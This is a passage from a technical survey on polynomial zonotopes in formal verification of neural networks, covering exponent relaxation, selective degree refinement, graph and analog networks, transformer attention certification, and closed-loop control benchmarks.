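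Lowering the threshold can make the result more accurate, but a very low threshold triggers so many new boxes that the result becomes less accurate. Kochdumper and Althoff also limit the number of dependent factors after restructuring, to 50 by default. Staying below this limit may require enclosing terms that contain other dependent factors.

### Exponent relaxation

Order reduction keeps a term exactly or cuts all its links. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, propose something in between: replace a monomial with a similar one that the set already contains, and add the difference as an error. The steps for one pair of terms are:

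1. Find two monomials that differ only in the exponent of one factor.
2. Change the first monomial's exponent to match the second.
3. Find the largest difference between the two powers on [−1, 1]. Multiply the first term's generator by this number and add the result as a new independent generator.
4. Add the two dependent generators together, since their monomials are now equal.

The error is small because consecutive odd powers of α differ little on [−1, 1], as do consecutive even powers. The largest difference is 0.385 between α and α³, 0.186 between α³ and α⁵, and 0.123 between α⁵ and α⁷.

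Ladner and Althoff illustrate the method with the set

(2, 2) + α₁α₂⁴(1, 2) + α₁α₂²(−1, 3)

In the first coordinate, the two terms nearly cancel. The zonotope enclosure misses this and gives a range of [0, 4]. For relaxation, the largest difference between α₂⁴ and α₂² is 0.25, where α₂² = 0.5. Changing the exponent 4 to 2 therefore adds an error generator of 0.25 · (1, 2), and merging the two terms gives

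(2, 2) + α₁α₂²(0, 5) + β₁(0.25, 0.5)

The first coordinate now has the range [1.75, 2.25], which is exact.

Relaxation makes the bounds on the second coordinate slightly worse. The exact range is [−3, 7], which the plain zonotope enclosure also gives, but after relaxation it is [−3.5, 7.5]. The two terms add up in this coordinate, so there was no cancellation to preserve and the error only widens the range. Relaxation is still worthwhile overall, because it reduces the area of the zonotope enclosure from 20 to 5, compared with about 1.7 for the true set.

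If all exponents of the changed monomial are even, the error has only one sign. Shifting the centre then covers half the error, so the new generator need only be half as long. If two monomials differ in several exponents, the method changes one exponent at a time and adds the errors.

Replacing higher powers with lower ones can give much tighter bounds than a zonotope enclosure when many terms cancel. The zonotope enclosure of 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α is [−41, 41], but the polynomial stays within [−1, 1]. Changing α⁵ to α³ adds an error of at most 16 · 0.186 = 2.97 and leaves −4α³ + 5α. Changing α³ to α adds at most 4 · 0.385 = 1.54 and leaves α. The bounds become ±(1 + 2.97 + 1.54), or about ±5.5.

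If the generators point the same way, relaxation makes the bounds worse. For α ∈ [−1, 1], the sum α + α³ has the exact range [−2, 2], and its zonotope enclosure gives the same bounds. Relaxing the sum to 2α with an error of ±0.385 widens them to [−2.385, 2.385].

One relaxation removes a dependent generator and adds an independent one, so the total stays the same. The total falls only when an order reduction follows. That reduction loosens the enclosure less than it would have before the relaxation, because terms that nearly cancel have already become one short term.

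### Choosing which terms to merge

A set can contain thousands of possible pairs, so Ladner and Althoff use a graph to choose among them. Each dependent generator is a node. An arrow leads from one node to another if their monomials differ in only one exponent, which is smaller in the second. The two exponents must both be odd or both be even, unless the smaller one is 0. This rule matters because α² and α³, for example, differ by 2 at α = −1. An arrow's weight is the largest difference between the two powers.

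For each node, the algorithm keeps only the outgoing arrow with the smallest weight. For the polynomial with α, α³ and α⁵, this leaves arrows from α⁵ to α³ and from α³ to α. Exponents decrease along every arrow, so the graph cannot contain a loop. The algorithm starts with the nodes that have no incoming arrows, merges each into its target, and continues until no arrows remain.

A threshold η stops the method from lowering an exponent below a chosen value. Raising the threshold keeps the set closer to the original but simplifies it less. Ladner and Althoff use η = 1 in their experiments, which rules out lowering an exponent to 0. Doing so would be of little use, because a positive power of α can differ from 1 by as much as 1 if the power is even, or 2 if it is odd, so the error would be at least as large as the term itself.

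With η = 1, a single quadratic layer on a box of inputs produces no terms to merge, since its monomials contain only the exponents 1 and 2. A second quadratic layer introduces the exponents 3 and 4, which the method can lower to 1 and 2. The method therefore helps most with sets that have passed through several layers of degree 2 or higher.

The algorithm chooses arrows without considering where the generators point, so it may merge terms that add up instead of cancelling. Ladner and Althoff suggest that preferring generators with opposite directions could work better. Building the graph also requires comparing every pair of dependent generators, so the time grows with the square of their number. A million generators would need about 10¹² comparisons.

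### Tests of exponent relaxation

Ladner and Althoff tested the method on one image of a handwritten digit, using a five-layer classifier with 256 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They raised the margin on each pixel from 0.05 to 0.075, at which ordinary zonotopes could no longer prove that the label stays the same. Before the polynomial calculation, they replaced the network with a much smaller one with proven error bounds, so that a proof for the small network also covers the original.

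| Method | Splits the output set | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | no | 0.05 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | no | 0.16 s | unknown |
| Polynomial zonotope | yes | 23.22 s | verified |
| Polynomial zonotope with relaxation | no | 0.27 s | verified |

Relaxation was 86 times faster than splitting. The polynomial zonotope had failed without either of them, so its formula already contained enough information for the proof, but the zonotope enclosure discarded that information. The test used only one image and a reduced network, so it does not show how often this happens.

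A broader test used random networks of twelve types, six with sigmoid and six with ReLU neurons, and 50 runs for each type. Ladner and Althoff relaxed and reduced each output set, then divided the size of the result by the size without relaxation. A ratio below 1 means that relaxation gave the tighter result. They also compared it with recursive splitting of the unrelaxed set. The table gives the ratios for the smallest and largest networks, where "area" is the area of the zonotope enclosure in its two main directions and "reach" is how far the set extends in random directions:

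| Network | Area, no splitting | Area, against splitting | Reach, no splitting | Reach, against splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 | 0.70 | 3.14 | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Sigmoid, 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 50 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| ReLU, 2 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 | 0.31 | 4.96 | 0.57 | 1.98 |
| ReLU, 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 50 | 0.19 | 2.85 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

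Without splitting, relaxation gave tighter results on average for all twelve types of network, by every measure. Splitting gave a smaller area for every type except the largest sigmoid network, probably because that had too many factors. For the reach in random directions, relaxation did better than splitting on three types and came within 10 per cent of it on three others.

The ratios for the volume of the interval bounds look far more extreme because each volume is the product of ten output widths. For the largest ReLU network, the volume was 0.0004 times that of the unrelaxed set without splitting and 802 times that of the split set. These ratios correspond to intervals a little under half as wide per output in the first comparison and about twice as wide in the second.

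### Raising the degree only where it matters

A verifier can also avoid creating most of the terms. The 2023 refinement method of Ladner and Althoff starts with a straight line for every neuron and raises the degree in selected places until the proof succeeds:

1. Pass the set through the network and check the specification. If it holds, stop.
2. Give each neuron a score that estimates how much a better approximation would tighten the output.
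3. Choose one layer and raise the degree of some or all of its neurons by one.
4. Repeat until the proof succeeds or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

The score is the neuron's approximation error multiplied by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's outputs. The method computes the derivative of each output with respect to the neuron's input at a random point of the input set. The sensitivity is the length of the vector of these derivatives.

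Suppose one neuron has an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.1, and another has an error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 2. Their scores are 0.05 and 0.2, so the second neuron ranks first although its error is a fifth as large.

A derivative at one point can be misleading. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input is negative at the random point has zero sensitivity there, even if its input is positive elsewhere in the set. An inaccurate score only wastes effort, because the enclosure is sound for any choice of degrees.

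The neuron-by-neuron version raises the highest-scoring neuron and all neurons in the same layer that score at least a chosen fraction as high (0.1 in the experiments). The layer-by-layer version raises all neurons in the layer with the largest combined score. Raising the whole layer adds no further generators and usually gave tighter results, so Ladner and Althoff saw no benefit in working neuron by neuron in their implementation.

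Between rounds, the method keeps the tightest bounds on each neuron's input, along with partial proofs. For example, if it has proved that a classifier's correct label scores higher than label 7 for all inputs, the next round skips that comparison, and the sensitivities depend only on the labels not yet ruled out.

### How well the sensitivity score works

Ladner and Althoff compared six ways of scoring neurons on random sigmoid networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. They used ten networks for each depth, allowed 15 rounds and measured the area of the final output set.

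Of the 60 networks with three to eight nonlinear layers, error multiplied by sensitivity gave the smallest area for 52, and error alone did for the other eight. Equal scores, random scores and sensitivity alone never did. But with two nonlinear layers, the combined score was best for only one network in ten, and random scores did as well as error alone.

Using the error alone, the method refined mainly the early layers. When it also used the sensitivity, it spread the refinements more evenly, because a small error in a late layer can affect the output more than a larger one near the input. This also allowed more rounds of refinement before order reduction made the set grow drastically.

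In the test on ten digit images, the classifier had six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, and the original margin on each pixel was 0.012. For the six images with published figures, the refined proofs succeeded at margins from 0.0125 to 0.0257. The average time was 48 seconds, against the benchmark's five-minute limit. The test used only images that could be verified using straight lines at the original margin, so it doesn't cover images that were difficult from the start.

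For the quadrotor, the method fixed the degrees once, from the initial set, and used them at every later time step. The proof took 296 seconds, compared with 1,533 for POLAR. The attempt with straight lines in every layer took 15 seconds but failed.

### Quadratic layers first, linear layers later

A simpler rule is to use quadratics in the first layers and straight lines in the rest, as Kochdumper and colleagues did for the aircraft networks.

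The number of terms depends strongly on which layer is quadratic. Suppose a network has five uncertain inputs and three layers of 50 neurons, and each neuron adds an error generator. If only the first layer is quadratic, it turns the 5 input generators into 20 and adds 50 error generators. The two linear layers add 50 each, for a total of 170. If only the third layer is quadratic, it squares a set that already has 105 generators, and the total is 5,720.

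Linear layers also preserve the curvature that an earlier quadratic layer has captured. They multiply each monomial's generator by a number but leave the monomial unchanged, so a term such as α₁² reaches the output, where it can still cancel. A quadratic layer at the end cannot restore dependencies that earlier linear approximations have lost.

The automatic method often arrives at a similar pattern. On a small random network with three nonlinear layers, six rounds of layer-by-layer refinement gave degree 5 in the first layer and degree 2 in the other two. But favouring early layers is not always best. One of the six scores did this by dividing each neuron's error by its layer number, and it never gave the tightest result in networks with three or more nonlinear layers. The fixed rule needs only one pass through the network, whereas the sensitivity score can find a late layer that matters.

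### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it gives up | Effect on the number of generators |
|---|---|---|
| Order reduction | all links of the short terms | guarantees a limit |
| Exponent relaxation | the difference between similar powers | none until a reduction follows |
| Selective refinement | accuracy in layers that stay linear, and time for repeated passes | avoids new products but sets no limit |

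Only order reduction guarantees that a set stays below a chosen size. Each approximation error adds another generator, so a calculation over many time steps needs order reduction even if every layer is linear. Selective refinement prevents some terms from being created, which leaves fewer for order reduction to remove.

Relaxation should come before reduction, because it cannot merge terms that have already been boxed. Suppose 16α⁵ − 20α³ + 5α must be stored with only two generators. A reduction by length keeps −20α³ and boxes the other two terms, so the bounds stay at ±41. Relaxing first leaves a term in α and two error generators, and the error generators combine into one without further loss. The result also has two generators, but its bounds are about ±5.5.

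## Layers that multiply two uncertain matrices

In the networks described so far, products of factors came from approximating an activation function with a polynomial. Some models multiply uncertain quantities by design. A graph network with uncertain connections multiplies uncertain data by an uncertain matrix, an analog chip multiplies its inputs by uncertain weights, and a transformer multiplies different parts of its input together. Polynomial zonotopes can represent all these products exactly. The difficulties are the number of terms and the non-polynomial steps between products.

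### Matrix polynomial zonotopes

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff extend the definition of a polynomial zonotope from vectors to matrices in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*. The centre and the generators become matrices of equal size, while the factors and the exponent matrix do not change.

Stacking the columns of each matrix in the set into one vector gives an ordinary polynomial zonotope. A verifier can therefore stack the set, pass it through an activation layer in the usual way and turn the result back into matrices. Multiplying the set by a known matrix, from the left or the right, is exact and adds no generators.

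To multiply two uncertain matrices M₁ and M₂, the verifier multiplies the centre and every generator of M₁ by the centre and every generator of M₂. This is a quadratic map, because each entry of the product is a sum of products of two numbers. If M₁ has h₁ dependent generators, M₂ has h₂, and neither has independent ones, the result has

h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂

generators before merging. The matrix dimensions don't affect this count, and a graphics processor can compute the separate products in parallel.

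For example, let M₁ be a row and M₂ a column that share the factor α₁:

M₁ = (2, 1) + α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0, 0.5)
M₂ = (1, 3)ᵀ + α₁(−1, 1)ᵀ

With h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, the product has five generators:

| Part of M₁ | Part of M₂ | Term |
|---|---|---|
| centre | centre | 5 |
| centre | α₁ | −α₁ |
| α₁ | centre | α₁ |
| α₂ | centre | 1.5α₂ |
| α₁ | α₁ | −α₁² |
| α₂ | α₁ | 0.5α₁α₂ |

The two linear terms in α₁ cancel, leaving 5 + 1.5α₂ − α₁² + 0.5α₁α₂. Its exact range is [2, 6.5625], and bounding each term separately gives [2, 7]. Interval arithmetic on the matrix entries gives [1, 12].

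### Graph networks with uncertain connections

A graph convolutional network works on nodes joined by edges, such as publications joined by citations. Each node has a list of numbers, its features. In a message-passing step, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours:

H_new = P H W, with P = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

H holds the features, one row per node, and W holds the trained weights. A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and adding the identity matrix I makes every node its own neighbour. D is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of neighbours, counting the node itself. An activation function follows each step.

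If only the features are uncertain, P is a known matrix and the step is exact. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff also allow uncertain edges, each with weight 0.5 + 0.5α, which is 0 when the edge is absent and 1 when it is present. One calculation then covers all 2ʰ graphs that h uncertain edges allow. It also covers fractional weights, which cannot occur and may make the enclosure larger.

Suppose two nodes are joined by one uncertain edge of weight a. Each node has weighted degree 1 + a, counting its self-loop, so P combines 1/(1 + a) of the node's own feature with a/(1 + a) of the other's. If both features are 1, the result is 1 for every a. Interval arithmetic gives [0.5, 2] because it lets a take different values in A and D.

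The inverse square root in P is not a polynomial, so the verifier approximates it. On [1, 2], the line through the endpoints of the curve 1/√x is at most 0.038 above it. With this line, the enclosure for the two nodes has a range of about [0.90, 1.09]. The error is much smaller for well-connected nodes, and is below 0.0003 on [10, 11].

P is a product of three uncertain matrices, so it can have on the order of h³ generators. Each message-passing step multiplies the features by P again, so after three steps the bound on the number of generators contains h⁹. This is polynomial in h, whereas checking every graph separately takes 2ʰ runs. Ignoring constants, h⁹ exceeds 2ʰ until h reaches 52. The single calculation was much faster in measurements than this comparison suggests. Its running time stayed low as edges were added, while enumeration soon became very slow.

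The tests used three datasets and networks with 64 neurons per node in the hidden layers:

| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes per graph | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 600 | 11–66 | 21 | 6 |
| Proteins | 1,113 | 4–238 | 4 | 2 |
| Cora (citations) | 1 | 2,708 | 1,433 | 7 |

For the two protein datasets, every feature could vary by 0.001, because larger margins quickly produced real misclassifications. The uncertain edges were all in the existing graph, so the tests covered missing edges but not additional ones. With three message-passing steps, the method verified almost all of the 50 sampled Proteins graphs but fewer of the Enzymes graphs. The study suggests this is because the smaller Enzymes graphs are less robust and their nodes have fewer neighbours, which makes the inverse square root harder to approximate.

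On Cora, only the edges were uncertain. To classify one publication after κ steps, the verifier needs only the nodes at most κ + 1 edges away. The extra edge is needed because P also depends on the neighbour counts of the nodes κ edges away. A typical calculation still started with about half of the graph, and verification rates were high with both two and three steps.

### Analog chips whose weights vary

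An analog neural network computes with electric currents, and small manufacturing differences make its weights vary from chip to chip. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) model this variation for a circuit that stores each weight in six bits. Their transistor model has more than 50 parameters, but two of them, φ₁ and φ₂, account for most of the variation in the output current. For each of the 64 possible weights, they fitted a polynomial of degree 3 in φ₁ and φ₂ and added a noise term φ₃ for everything else.

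All the weights use the same φ₁ and φ₂, so they vary together. Each layer's weight matrix is therefore a matrix polynomial zonotope, which multiplies the set from the previous layer. For a known input, the first layer gives degree 3 in φ₁ and φ₂. If the verifier approximates ReLU with straight lines, the second layer gives degree 6 and the third degree 9. With only two factors, these layers have at most 10, 28 and 55 monomials, so the sets stay small.

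The networks were small too. The largest handwritten-digit classifier had 14-by-14-pixel input images, one 7-by-7 filter, a layer of 64 neurons and ten outputs. Simulating 1,000 variations of its circuit for one image took 84,409 seconds on a workstation, while computing the enclosure took 3.37 seconds on a home computer. Fitting the weight polynomials took another 12 minutes, but this only has to be done once for all networks that use the circuit.

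The result is a proof about the polynomial model within a chosen parameter range, and some real chips fall outside it. With φ₁ and φ₂ within three standard deviations (3σ) of their nominal values, the enclosures contained between 97.8 and 99.5 per cent of the simulated outputs, depending on the network. The share of test inputs with a provably correct label fell as the range grew:

| Network | Nominal accuracy | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
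|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues describe the 2σ results as competitive with the nominal accuracy, which is fair for the breast cancer network but not for the convolutional one, whose accuracy falls by 29 percentage points. They also expect convolutional networks to be more robust because such networks have fewer weights, but at 2σ and 3σ the convolutional network has a lower verified accuracy than the fully connected one.

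An experiment tested whether the higher-degree terms matter by repeating an Iris example with ordinary zonotopes, which required reducing the model to degree 1. The zonotope enclosure crossed the boundary between two classes, so the proof failed, whereas it succeeded with the polynomial zonotope.

### The degree through one attention head

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is

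aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights sᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ sᵢⱼvⱼ.

If every coordinate of the token vectors has its own factor, the degree develops as follows:

| Stage | Degree |
|---|---|
| Token vectors | 1 |
| Queries, keys and values | 1 |
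| Scores | 2 |
| Weights, if softmax is approximated as linear in the scores | 2 |
| Weights multiplied by values | 3 |

A quadratic approximation of softmax would give attention weights of degree 4 and an output of degree 5. Even if softmax and all other nonlinear functions are approximated linearly, each attention layer triples the degree, so the degree would reach 3¹², or 531,441, after the 12 layers of the language model GPT-2.

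Researchers usually establish what an attention head does on individual inputs, for example by observing that it attends to a repeated name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the exact scores to check whether such findings still hold when every coordinate of every token vector can change by up to ε.

Its smallest model has two layers, two heads per layer, four tokens with eight coordinates each, and 1,218 parameters. A query and a key from different tokens have eight generators each, so their score has 8 + 8 + 64 = 80 generators. In GPT-2 small, with 768 coordinates per token, a score would have about 590,000. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing these generators by computing the bounds directly from the weight matrices.

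Finding the token with the largest weight doesn't require softmax, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Token j has the largest weight if aᵢⱼ − aᵢₖ is positive for every other token k. Both scores contain the same query, so many terms can cancel in the difference. If no non-polynomial step comes before the head, the difference is an exact polynomial of degree 2.

### What softmax and layer normalisation do to the exact terms

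Softmax contains exponentials and a division, so its output is no longer a polynomial in the factors. A simple method computes an interval for each weight, multiplies the values by the midpoints of these intervals, and covers the remainder with independent generators. The head's output then has degree 1 again, because the intervals replace all the degree-2 terms from the scores.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, derive the tightest bound possible from score intervals alone. A softmax-weighted sum with fixed coefficients is largest when every score is at one end of its interval. Once the coefficients are sorted, the number of endpoint combinations to check is roughly the number of tokens. They prove that any tighter bound needs more information, such as how the scores depend on each other or on the values. A polynomial zonotope can supply this information if it preserves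 these dependencies through softmax.

Zhang and colleagues do this by approximating each weight linearly around its value for the unchanged input. The approximation keeps the degree-2 terms, and multiplying the weights by the value vectors gives terms of degree 3. Before the next attention layer, they give each independent generator a new dependent factor, so that products with it can still cancel. With these changes and a better treatment of ReLU, the share of second-layer queries for which they certified the most-attended token rose from 25 to 80 per cent for vectors of length 8, and from 4.2 to 75 per cent for length 16.

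Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a token vector and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear and therefore exact, but dividing by the standard deviation isn't polynomial, so it adds independent generators. GPT-2 normalises the vectors before computing queries and keys, so even its first scores are not exact polynomials. BERT-tiny, a text model with 4.4 million parameters, normalises after attention, so its first scores are exact.

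Both operations also provide equations that limit the excess, and constrained polynomial zonotopes can store such equations with the set. Suppose three weights must sum to 1 and lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The lower ends add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, although the intervals alone would allow the first two to be equal.

After layer normalisation, before any rescaling, the d coordinates of a vector add up to 0 and their squares add up to at most d. If one coordinate is z, the others add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). It follows that z can't exceed √(d − 1) in size, however loose the earlier enclosures were. The table shows the average width of the output bounds after two layers of the small model:

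| Equations used | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.10 | 8.3 |
| Softmax | 0.70 | 656 |
| Both | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| Interval arithmetic | 63.7 | 76.6 |

Without the equations, the polynomial zonotope is far worse than intervals at ε = 0.1. The equations prevent this, but the resulting bound can still be uninformative. In a model with 265,000 parameters, its width stayed at about 234 as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.1, so it no longer reflected how uncertain the input was.

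### A polynomial enclosure of softmax

Xie and Alanwar enclose softmax by breaking it into functions of one variable, to which the Chebyshev approximations described earlier apply. For three scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, let d₂ = s₂ − s₁ and d₃ = s₃ − s₁. The first weight is then

1 / (1 + e^d₂ + e^d₃) = σ(−L), with L = d₂ + softplus(d₃ − d₂)

where σ is the sigmoid and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The verifier proceeds as follows:

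1. Subtract the scores exactly, so that shared terms cancel.
2. Approximate softplus by a polynomial on the range of d₃ − d₂ and add the error.
3. Add d₂ to obtain L.
4. Approximate the sigmoid on the range of −L and add the error.

A fourth score would require another softplus step. If the scores have degree 2 and both approximations are quadratic, the weight has degree 8, and multiplying it by a value gives degree 9. That is well above the limit of 2 or 3 that Xie and Alanwar usually set for stored monomials.

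Approximating the exponentials and the division directly fails when the scores vary widely. On [−4, 4], the Chebyshev quadratic for eˣ falls to about −3.2. The resulting enclosure of the denominator 1 + eˣ contains zero, so dividing by it gives no finite bound, even though the true denominator is always greater than 1. Using softplus and the sigmoid avoids this division.

For three uncertain scores, linear approximations gave an output set with 6.3 times the true area. At degree 8, Taylor polynomials reduced this to 3.6 times and Chebyshev polynomials to 1.3 times. These areas use measured approximation errors, so they indicate how accurate the polynomials are but don't prove it.

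A separate test with proven error bounds measured how much the scores of a trained three-class classifier could vary while the winning class provably kept a probability above 0.5. Chebyshev polynomials allowed 1.23 times as much variation on average as Taylor polynomials of the same degree. Both tests apply softmax to a classifier's final scores, so they don't show how the enclosure behaves inside an attention head, where the softmax output multiplies uncertain values and the product passes to further layers.

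### Bounding a product with planes

Linear methods replace each product in a score with an upper and a lower plane. Suppose q lies between q₋ and q₊, and k between k₋ and k₊. Since (q − q₋)(k₊ − k) is never negative, multiplying it out gives an upper bound that is linear in q and k:

qk ≤ k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) uses this plane and a similar one for the lower bound. For q and k in [−1, 1], the upper plane is q − k + 1. It is exact at q = k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, although the product is −1. A second valid plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is also −1.

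Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes. If U₁ and U₂ are their values, the smaller one is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

This is tighter than either plane alone, but it isn't linear. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower bound λx, for any λ between 0 and 1, gives the linear bound (1 − λ)U₁ + λU₂. The method of Shi and colleagues is the case λ = 0.

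One version of the new verifier chooses λ = 0 or 1 by comparing the two ends of the range of U₁ − U₂. If this range comes from the separate intervals of q and k, as in the published formula, both ends are always the same distance from zero. The comparison can therefore favor one plane only if the verifier also accounts for links between q and k. For each product, the other version searches for the best λ with the gradient methods used to train networks.

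Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including the four-layer TinyBERT, on 140 tasks each. In each task, only one word's vector could change. On six-layer models, the search version verified changes up to 3.6 times as large as those the λ = 0 method verified, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times as large. On one-layer models, the gains were small or absent. The standard models used a simplified layer normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation.

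Even the best planes treat every product in a score separately, so they lose any cancellation between products. For the query (x, x) and the key (y, −y), with x and y in [−1, 1], the score before division by √d is xy − xy, which is always 0. A polynomial zonotope computes exactly 0, while the planes give [−4, 4] with λ = 0 and [−2, 2] with λ = 0.5. In GPT-2, every score is a sum of 64 products, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the linear method's poor results on this model to such lost cancellation.

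### Results on pretrained transformers

The table gives the percentage of queries for which each method certified that the most-attended token stays the same. "No change found" is the percentage for which random samples and a targeted search found no counterexample, so a sound method can't exceed it.

| Model and attention layer | ε | Polynomial | Planes | Intervals | No change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
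| Small model, first | 0.02 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 |
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 90.9 |

For their second-layer results, Zhang and colleagues approximate all earlier layers at once with a linear function of the input, which gives an ordinary zonotope, and use exact products only in the attention layer under study. When they instead passed a polynomial zonotope through the earlier layers of a four-layer model, the share of certified queries fell to 12.5 per cent in the third layer and to zero in the fourth.

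The team estimates the error bound for this linear approximation from 30 sampled points and multiplies it by a safety factor. They call the results sound, but an estimate from samples doesn't guarantee soundness. With a factor of 1.5, a targeted search overturned two certified GPT-2 predictions, and the team raised the factor to 2. A proven bound exists, but on the four-layer model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

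Some of the reported certificates must be wrong. In the fourth layer of that model, the method certified 85 per cent of the queries at ε = 0.005, but the search changed 20 per cent of all the queries. In GPT-2's first layer, the method certified that selected tokens keep enough of the attention for 95.4 per cent of the queries, but the search found violations for 11.0 per cent of all the queries. The results for the small model's first layer are more reliable because they use exact scores and need no sampled error bound.

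The method also distinguished between two GPT-2 heads that earlier research had identified as having the same role, attending to repeated names. At ε = 0.0005, it certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. But the second head attended to the expected token in only 36 sentences even without perturbation, and a missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable.

GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, is the largest model in these studies. The calculation took about 45 minutes per input and reached only the second of its 24 attention layers. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the predicted next token stays the same for the complete GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They reported success for 98 per cent of 50 inputs at ε = 0.0005 and 40 per cent at ε = 0.002, again with sampled error bounds. Earlier work that passed polynomial zonotopes through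 every layer used transformers with far fewer than a million parameters.

Deployed language models are much larger than GPT-2 medium. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 490 times as many. The GPT-2 tests used inputs of only eight tokens, whereas deployed models process many thousands. The tests also permitted only an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7 per cent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest alternative, so these certificates don't cover the replacement of a single word.

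## How the method performs against its alternatives

Polynomial zonotopes perform best on systems that a small neural network controls over many time steps. For a single pass through a large ReLU network, the leading tools instead use linear bounds and split the problem into many cases on a graphics processor.

### Systems that evolve without a network

Kochdumper and Althoff tested their sparse form on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system whose trajectories settle into one closed orbit. With the same settings for every representation, the sparse form was slowest at 16.52 seconds, compared with 13.38 seconds for Althoff's older degree-2 form and 9.33 seconds for ordinary zonotopes. However, only the sparse form's enclosure was tight enough to prove without splitting that the orbit is stable.

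The second test allowed splitting so that every representation could complete the proof. The task was to prove that the engine torque in a car's drivetrain, modelled with 11 state variables, stays at or above 59 newton metres from 1.5 seconds onwards. The starting set was half as wide as in the published benchmark. The sparse form needed no splits and took 15 seconds, while the degree-2 form took 93 seconds and ordinary zonotopes took 221 seconds.

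On a spacecraft rendezvous problem with four state variables, the sparse form took 10.1 seconds and five other tools took between 11.8 and 295 seconds. The next fastest was the group's own toolbox, CORA, with ordinary zonotopes. Because the times come from different machines, the 1.7-second difference is too small to show an advantage.

### Why errors compound in a closed loop

When a neural network controls the system, Kochdumper and colleagues repeat four steps in every control cycle:

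1. Pass the current set of states through the network to enclose its outputs.
2. Join the states and the outputs into one set that keeps their shared factors.
3. Compute how the physical system moves while the network's output stays constant.
4. Drop the output and start the next cycle from the new set of states.

A verifier that stores the state and the controller output as separate intervals ignores the dependence between them, so its enclosure can grow even when the system is stable. Suppose a state x starts in [−1, 1], the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the new state is x + u. The true state halves in every cycle, so after ten cycles it lies within 0.001 of zero. With separate intervals, the verifier adds [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Its enclosure grows by half in every cycle and reaches about ±58 after ten.

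A tool can bound a network accurately on its own and still perform badly in a loop. Trapiello and colleagues observe that chaining separate tools for the network and the physical system gives coarse results, because the links between inputs and outputs are lost each time one tool passes its result to the other.

Splitting the starting set reduces the overapproximation, but halving the range of each of six state variables gives 64 pieces, and the verifier has to propagate each one through every cycle. A representation that makes splitting unnecessary can therefore be slower per step but faster overall, as it was on the drivetrain.

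### The 2022 results on network-controlled systems

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with six tools on ten control systems, some of them with several controllers. The table gives the times in seconds for controllers with tanh neurons, next to two tools that use Taylor models:

| System | State variables | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 48 | 25 | 8 |
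| B2 | 2 | failed | 3 | failed |
| B3 | 2 | 43 | 38 | 3 |
| B4 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| B5 | 3 | 168 | 31 | 2 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 1,512 | 312 | 2 |

The advantage is largest on the system with the most state variables. On B2, only POLAR completed the proof.

Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slower times of the Taylor-model tools to the rapid growth of the remainder, the box that holds the approximation errors. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such rotations, with a new box drawn around the previous one each time, the box is 16 times as wide, although the square is back where it started. Rotating a zonotope doesn't cause this growth, because its generators can be rotated directly. Verisig 2.0 also expands each neuron in a Taylor series, which is usually less accurate than regression.

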